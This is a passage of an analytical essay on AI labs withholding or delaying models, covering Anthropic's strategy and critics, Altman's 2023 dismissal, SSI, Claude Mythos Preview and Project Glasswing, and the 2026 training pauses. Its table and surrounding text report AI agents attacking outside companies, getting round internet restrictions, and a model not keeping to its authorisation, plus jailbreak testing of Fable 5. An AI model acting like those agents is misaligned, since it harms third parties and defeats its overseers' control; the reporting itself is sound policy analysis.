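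In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions and asked what kind of company it was. The list included Anthropic's spending on computing power, the new RSP, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Calvin also cited Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In 2022 Gwern had understood the company's plan to be releasing only second-best models. If that was the plan, Anthropic's position had almost reversed.

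Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's long reply. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the items better, including the comment about second place, but he disagreed with the overall charge. He said the company had for many years followed a "race to the top" strategy, in which it raises the standard for everyone by showing that careful development is possible. He said he had learned repeatedly that careful practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

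He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as supporting a California law on AI safety when regulation was unpopular, using strong filters against biological weapons, and delaying Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts this but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. The list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but it doesn't show that the company needed to be at the front. A lab slightly behind could have supported the same law and used the same filters, although legislators and rivals might have paid less attention.

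### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh (2026) published the most developed criticism from a former insider, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, on 26 November 2026 and revised it on 1 December. He writes that he joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. He believes that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he objects to the effects of their central belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. He argues that this belief makes every decision that might put the company behind look harmful, and lets employees justify almost any compromise that keeps it in front.

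Zarkesh describes three stages in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether it should work on more capable models at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh arrived after Claude 3, so he did not witness the first two stages directly. He did see the recent decisions, and was disturbed by how much it took to justify any step that risked falling behind.

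Anthropic decided to stop offering some customers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data, but later reversed the decision. Zarkesh cites the reversal as an example of a safety policy giving way to competition. A company has more difficulty detecting misuse if it keeps no record of how people use a model, but business customers have ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Mowshowitz mentions data retention among the problems behind Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, which supports the view that commercial pressure played a part.

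Zarkesh accuses the company of significantly accelerating the race by advancing the frontier itself, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping China through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zarkesh also argues that the company's hostile view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

He does not estimate how much time was lost, so the first charge is an informed judgement. It is plausible for the years when Anthropic led, since a lab can't copy or chase an unreleased model. But OpenAI and Google were already competing hard with each other and would have worked on self-improving AI without Anthropic, though perhaps later.

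Armstrong and colleagues' race model treats the hostility between teams as fixed. Zarkesh's second charge explains why it might persist. Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals. An employee who starts to trust OpenAI also has to wonder whether his own work was necessary. Zarkesh says he recognised how much he had reasoned this way only after leaving.

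The same incentive could affect OpenAI's view of Anthropic, and some distrust is warranted. Amodei had specific complaints about Altman's honesty before he had a company to defend, though some of them rest on his word alone. The letter is a reason to check Anthropic's opinion of its rivals against other evidence, but it does not show that the opinion is wrong.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Two days after the letter first appeared, Nolan quoted a spokesperson who said that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Zarkesh disputes the idea of a race to the top. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports his argument that setting an example may have little effect on other labs without trust and cooperation.

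He wants Anthropic to support a shared limit on the pace of development, even if it loses its lead as a result. He does not ask it to shut down or to fall behind on purpose. He gives it a great deal of credit for its safety research and for recent sacrifices it made alone, and he thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to influence the other labs.

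## Safe Superintelligence and the departures from OpenAI in 2024

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful lab needed customers and had to be among the leading AI developers. Ilya Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI when they left in 2020, took the opposite approach when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. By then Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman, who was later reinstated, and his OpenAI team, which studied how to control superintelligent systems, had broken up.

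### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. Their only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was chief executive again within five days.

A fuller explanation came out in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified that, at the board's request, he had written a 52-page document about Altman's behaviour (CTech). In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). He had been thinking about the problem for about a year, and had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, "for a long time" (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined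 her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Toner told the jury that there was no single cause, and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

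*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, presents the quarrel as ideological, with Sutskever wanting to limit the models and Altman wanting a profitable company. The testimony fits that description only loosely, because the witnesses complained mainly about honesty, as Amodei had before 2020. Sutskever connected this to safety by saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Sutskever has conflicting interests, since he runs a competitor but also testified that he held about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, which would lose value if the court believed the worst about the company.

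Ilya Sutskever backed Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but it could not use that power when the workforce was ready to quit. A board that tried to hold back a valuable model over the staff's objections might have the same trouble.

While Altman was out, the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea (Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). He said that he opposed the merger, that the other directors were more supportive, and that it soon failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He was recalling a few hectic days from almost two years earlier.

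A merger would have put the Amodeis in charge of the company they had left. It would have removed one competitor, but the staff would probably have followed Altman to Microsoft, making Microsoft a new one.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Sam Altman. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another safety researcher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, stops working when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. The team therefore wanted to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are.

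OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over the four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added capacity. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and tripled its capacity every year. If the team kept 20 units, it would have 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI disbanded the team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

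Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving its promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike made the central complaint under his own name. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's turn towards products and revenue after ChatGPT's success left Sutskever's team with fewer resources for safety research, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

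Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a longer reply defending OpenAI's record. They said that there was no proven playbook for the path to AGI and that it would need rigorous testing at every step. They left the accusation that was easiest to check unanswered, since they gave no figure for the computing power the team had received.

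The argument for holding back a model depends on the claim that speed cuts into safety work, and Leike's resignation is some of the better evidence for that claim. It is weaker evidence that racing other labs was the cause, because millions of ChatGPT users needed the same GPUs as the safety researchers, and OpenAI might have served those users first even without a rival.

The complaint about culture came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had misused confidential information. The researchers denied this in an open letter and warned that colleagues might now be afraid to raise safety concerns, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026). They also wrote that OpenAI had once encouraged dissent and now punished conduct that used to be normal.

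### A lab with nothing to sell

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", they wrote in the announcement that The Decoder quoted. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) recounts that they wanted to work without the distraction of revenue targets or product launches. Sutskever said at the time that this would also keep the company out of a "competitive rat race".

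Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'" (GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). Trust and safety is internet companies' term for removing harmful posts and abusive users. A nuclear reactor's operator needs a licence from a regulator before switching it on, but SSI has described no outside body with that role.

SSI's plan goes further than any earlier decision to hold back a model. Other labs had delayed particular models for months or years, but SSI said in advance that it would release none of its intermediate models, however good they were. If it kept to this, users could not misuse those models, rivals could not learn from them, and SSI would have no customers to lose during a delay.

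SSI sells nothing and is also very secretive. In early 2025, it discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn and required applicants to leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals. These measures guard against the kind of rumour that undermined Anthropic's caution in 2022.

But SSI holds back only releases. Its founders said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so a rival has no reason to think SSI is going slowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, two years of secrecy could give a firm a lead equal to one year of full-speed work if safety research moves at half that speed. A nervous rival might assume SSI has such a lead even if it has nothing.

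### What the plan gives up

SSI's researchers get none of the information that other labs get from releases, such as the user reports that helped OpenAI improve GPT-4. SSI could invite outside testers without selling anything, but it has not said that it does. Without such testers, nobody outside the company could notice a problem that its staff all miss.

Under SSI's original plan, the public would also get no warning of the kind it got from ChatGPT before GPT-4. People's first experience of SSI's work would be a superintelligence, so the overhang would be as large as possible. The lessons that other labs learn from small failures would have to come from private tests or from the first days of the most powerful system ever released.

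Someone who believes in sudden takeoff would expect few of those lessons to apply to a superintelligence anyway. But that is a stronger reason to skip early releases than to skip outside testers, who could examine each system without it being released to the public.

SSI also has no income, and its investors have had to replace it.

| Date | Amount | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| By autumn 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
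| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $30 billion to $32 billion |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly $5 billion | No new figure |

The investment firm Greenoaks led the 2025 round. JNS gives the valuation as $30 billion, while The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* gives it as $32 billion, citing the Financial Times. Verdict reported the 2026 estimate, which came from Bloomberg. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts the total at $8 billion, the sum of the three amounts.

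That is a lot of money for a company with no product, but very little for a frontier lab. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twice as much. Once Anthropic's payments to SpaceX's AI subsidiary reach their full rate, about two and a half months of payments would equal all the money SSI has raised.

SSI's investors also complicate its promise of independence. By April 2025, Nvidia and Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, had both invested in SSI (Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*). Sutskever had helped found OpenAI so that Google would not build AGI alone.

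Sutskever has said that Meta offered to buy SSI and that he refused. Gross, SSI's chief executive, left for Meta on 29 June 2025, and Levy became president. Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors that SSI would stay independent (The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*).

### Sutskever's second thoughts

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and said that the field was returning to research (机器之心, *Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). This view supports the case for a small lab, because if progress depends on a new idea, a company with few chips can find it first.

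Sutskever had moved some way from SSI's founding position on release. He still saw merit in going straight for superintelligence, because a lab does better research when it can ignore daily market competition. But he said he now put more weight on AI being "deployed incrementally and in advance", mainly because people cannot imagine a powerful AI from essays about it and need to be shown one. He also thought that SSI might change its plan if superintelligence took a long time to arrive, and that even a lab that went straight for superintelligence would end up releasing it gradually.

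His idea of superintelligence made the old plan harder to defend. He described a system like an extremely able 15-year-old, which does not know every job at first but can learn any of them. It would keep learning through trial and error after it started work, so developers could not finish it in private and then hand it over. Tests before release would also be less useful for predicting how it might behave a year later.

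This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. It is more persuasive coming from him than from a company with customers, because he had left OpenAI and had no product to justify. It is less useful for predicting what SSI will do, since he gave no timetable and did not withdraw the original plan.

### SSI in late 2026

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia's money and its newest chips, the Vera Rubin systems, would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold in a year. SSI wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia's announcement (2026) still called SSI a "straight-shot" lab with one product, a safe superintelligence.

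Nvidia also disclosed that it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. Other labs could therefore tell that a well-informed investor had seen the work and thought it worth a large sum. A product would have revealed more, but raising the money still revealed a considerable amount for a company so secretive that it keeps visitors' phones in a cage.

In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote on X that he had access to a model that would be the most important release of the year. Many readers guessed that he meant SSI's, though he had not named the company and his firm backs many others. Globes reported speculation that the model could keep learning by updating its own weights as it read. It also reported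 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

When Singh described SSI on 22 October, she gave its aim and funding but mentioned no model, so Baker's date seems to have passed without a public launch. SSI then had more than 50 employees, far more computing power on order and no known revenue. Nobody outside a small circle can say whether it has a usable model, so outsiders can't tell whether it is holding anything back.

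If SSI never had a strong model, its policy has not delayed a race, and the company's main effects so far have been to hire good researchers and bring several billion dollars into the field. If it has one, SSI's silence may have kept rivals from copying the model for months, though the company's investors had begun to undo that by the summer. A commercial launch before superintelligence would end the experiment that Sutskever announced in 2024, but by his own later reasoning it might be the safer choice.

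### Where the other leavers went

SSI has had few imitators. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research-focused AI labs in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, so SSI's lack of one is ordinary. Its refusal to release one before superintelligence sets it apart. Among the labs Singh describes, SSI is the only one that former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its declared purpose. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab aims to build AI that extends human will and judgement. Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded TypeSafe AI because he thought language models were badly suited to automating software.

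Most people who left OpenAI over safety after 2023 did not found labs that train frontier models. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning. Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, started an institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. The cost of starting a frontier lab is probably part of the reason. Anthropic started with $124 million, while SSI has reportedly raised $8 billion and still relies on its chip supplier for the computing power to test its ideas at scale.

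## Claude Mythos Preview: limited access in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) of more than 240 pages, while Safe Superintelligence was saying almost nothing about its work. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar one.

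### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic said in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. (An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw to cause a crash, a theft or a takeover.) Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

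Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the launch, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 others. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. These groups support software that anyone may read and reuse, much of it written by volunteers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to these hacking skills and states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Anthropic did not cite fear of a race as a reason. It wrote that it was alarmed to see the world heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry, but it did not offer this as grounds for withholding the model. In the announcement, it argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which seems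 inconsistent with trying to calm a race.

Anthropic was also somewhat worried about how the model would behave. For the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a new model widely. That wider use began on 24 February. But Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, so misuse remained the main concern. It said it wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

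### How long the lead lasted

When it announced Mythos, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, soon tested the model independently. It published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and later ones in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

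| Results published | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

The April results suggest that OpenAI had nearly caught up 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. But the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), points out that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from 7 April. That version did better in the May results, though ten attempts per model is a very small sample. If the two models were equally good and succeeded nine times in total across 20 attempts, Mythos would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time by chance.

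Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, a difference of four or five months. At the trend's pace, OpenAI would have matched Mythos Preview in August or early September. That lead is shorter than Anthropic expected, although the uncertainty range includes the low end of Anthropic's estimate.

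AISI thought models were gaining hacking skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, other labs would reach the same level by building better programming tools, even if they didn't know about Mythos.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict limits on what it would do, and gave versions with fewer limits to security workers it had vetted. Anthropic held back the whole model rather than just a dangerous ability. Sceptics noted that no wave of attacks followed GPT-5.5's release. That is weak evidence about what would have happened with Mythos Preview, which was better at building exploits and would have been released before Anthropic had safeguards it trusted.

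### Finding flaws and repairing them

The *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but did not give a total for how many the partners had repaired. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of fixes in one release.

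Anthropic had also searched over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and here it published much fuller figures.

| Open-source flaws by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to developers, including some unchecked | 530 |
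| Reported serious flaws that developers had repaired | 75 |

Anthropic said many repairs were still to come because developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But it admitted that it was adding to the work of people who were already overloaded, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked the public record when the project was almost five months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 claimed flaws of all severities, of which Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is still under 2% of the total. Of the flaws that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the developers 51.3%. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a rival could have been close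 to matching Mythos Preview by then, so for open-source software most of the head start had passed before the repairs were made.

A better model could do little about this shortage of people. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair over 2,100 flaws. They did not have to wait for volunteers because they were fixing their own code.

Defenders may also have had little need for Mythos Preview to find flaws. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this, and that the jump in discoveries may partly reflect how much Anthropic spent on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Its clear advantage was in building exploits. Exploits help defenders prove that a flaw is real, which saves reviewers time, but they are essential to attackers. Epoch AI's findings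 therefore support keeping the model from the public more strongly than they support the claim that Glasswing's partners needed it.

### The White House objection

In late April Anthropic proposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, for a total of around 120. The White House objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials worried about security and reportedly also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

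The security worry had some basis, since Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview. But the government also had its own interests at stake. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it without conditions. By mid-April some agencies wanted Mythos anyway, and the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The National Security Agency was using it by the end of April (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*).

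The objection did not last long. On 2 June, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The new group was twice as large as the one it had proposed in April and included suppliers of power, water and health care.

In *AI #167*, Mowshowitz called the episode a veto and wrote that labs could probably no longer release models whenever they wanted. He doubted that the government had the legal power to impose one. No published rule set out what Anthropic had to show to win approval, so other labs could learn very little from the case about what the government would allow.

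### Fable 5: release, suspension and return

In its 2 June post, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later, and nine weeks after the April announcement, it released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic later said that testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so it must have had working safeguards by 2 June. It may not have trusted them yet, but nothing in the post suggested that it soon would. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it also monitored use and kept customers'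 data for 30 days to help catch attacks.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the only way to comply at once was to disable the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter contained no details, but it believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, somebody had asked Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, and it had found a few minor, known ones. Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

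This account comes only from Anthropic, and the government may have known more than it said. If the account is right, the two sides applied very different standards. Anthropic wanted to make broad attacks difficult and catch them quickly. The government treated one narrow failure as enough to withdraw a model, and Anthropic argued that this standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

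The suspension was temporary. By 6 October Anthropic was offering vetted security teams its latest models, including Mythos 5.1, through three tiers of access, and it had moved Glasswing's members into one of them. By then, Anthropic was mainly restricting what particular customers could do with a model, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.5.

### Criticisms and replies

Security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. Altman, whose company sells the main competing product, spoke of "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*.

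In its review, Epoch AI supports Schneier's doubts about finding flaws but concludes that the danger was more than hype, because the advance in exploits was real. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details at first, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but that does not explain why its own totals were still inconsistent months later. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares the decision with OpenAI's in 2019. He argues that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of a general worry about machine-written text, while Anthropic faced a specific danger. Anthropic could also point to flaws that developers had already repaired, so outsiders did not have to take the whole warning on trust.

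Glasswing also protected some people before others. Large technology companies and a big bank got the model in April, while most hospitals and water companies had to wait at least until June. Anthropic answered that billions of people use its partners' software and so benefit from the repairs too, but they benefit only once they install the update. Until then, a published repair can also show an attacker where to look, and a small organisation without security staff is likely to be slow to install it. Most of the money also went to the wrong part of the problem, with up to $100 million for searching and $4 million for the groups that support open-source developers.

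The most troubling criticism concerns Anthropic's power. For several months, one private company held a list of unrepaired flaws in much of the world's software and a model that could turn them into attacks. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic could in theory have used them itself, though nobody has shown that it did. Anthropic also decided who could defend themselves first, at least until the White House intervened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar complaint about the military's use of AI, telling Congress that Anthropic's leader, whom he called an "ideological lunatic", shouldn't have sole control over what the Defense Department does. Hegseth was in a lawsuit with the company and was not talking about Glasswing, but the same objection could apply to any chief executive who alone decides who gets a model like Mythos.

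Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work, but in October it was still choosing the users. A government that wants the model for its own agencies is not independent either, and giving it the final say transfers the power to the government without reducing it much.

### Announcing a model while withholding it

A company can withhold a model to prevent misuse without keeping it secret. Software companies need to know why they are suddenly receiving so many reports, and their customers need to know that updates are urgent. Anthropic could have been quieter, since many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. But Anthropic says the publicity prompted many organisations outside the programme to check their own code with models they could already buy.

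Anthropic, though, gave up almost all the protection against a race that secrecy could have provided. It told its rivals that such a model existed, published the model's test scores, and set a price for it. It also gave access to Google, which builds competing models, and to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. A Google engineer could learn what Mythos Preview could do by using it.

This openness may have done little harm, because the rivals were already close. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 23 days after the announcement, and OpenAI could hardly have trained a frontier model in that time. A lab with a two-year lead would have risked far more by being as open.

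If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, attackers would have gained a powerful tool before its safeguards were ready. Limited access looks clearly better than that, even if developers repaired fewer flaws than the publicity suggested.

The limited release compares less favourably with never building the model. Without it, on Epoch AI's figures, a model as good at exploits would have appeared between August, if OpenAI kept its pace, and November, if progress only followed the trend. The public got Fable 5 in June, so Anthropic brought this class of model into general use two to five months early. In return, its partners got a few months to search their code with a tool that outsiders lacked. Companies with large security teams could use those months well, but volunteer developers already had more reports than they could handle and would probably have gained more from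 a later start.

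## Delays in late 2026 and the attempt to make them mutual

Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview when it limited access to the model. Between July and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also postponed training. Both companies explained their decisions publicly and asked their rivals to accept common limits.

### What the labs stopped

| 2026 | What the lab delayed | Reason given | How long |
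|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI: training of its newest models | Its own agents had attacked outside companies | Two weeks for one kind of training; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training tasks | Security, after incidents in its own tests | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| September | OpenAI: full access to GPT-6 Astra | Its hacking ability | Public version released; strongest hacking functions restricted |
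| September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Agents had got round internet restrictions | Unclear in early December |
| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Shelved |
| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Misuse detection needed improving | Still paused on 30 November |
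| November | Anthropic: training of its next frontier model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January |

In July, Altman said that the attack by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He may have meant the start of the pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August, when it also moved resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI was worried about alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, as well as security. The two weeks and the restart date in the table come from OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its August pauses in a post at the end of that month.

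OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Astra was the first model it had classed at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, so the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers gets the full model. Anthropic had separated Mythos 5 from Fable 5 in much the same way.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a held-back model in this period. OpenAI had a version good enough to test but cancelled a planned launch, a decision the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. OpenAI's reported reason was the model's behaviour, which would have been a problem even with well-chosen users, and not what rivals might learn from the model.

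Earlier that month OpenAI had paused nearly all work with tools on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted around the start of December that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the pause had ended.

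Amodei announced Anthropic's longest training delay on 30 November, in the second of two essays about slowing down. He said no security incident had prompted it (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026; The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admitted they would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

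Anthropic used the delay for safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior team leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that total is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the issues were. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start training in November, because only the company knew its schedule.

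Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed using one of them fully inside the company. It therefore seems to have had at least one usable model that the public could not use.

### From silence to a public offer

In 2022 Anthropic kept Claude private without telling its rivals why, so none of them could respond by holding back too. By 2026 labs were offering to hold back if others did. Lawfare quotes one market-leading AI company as saying it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

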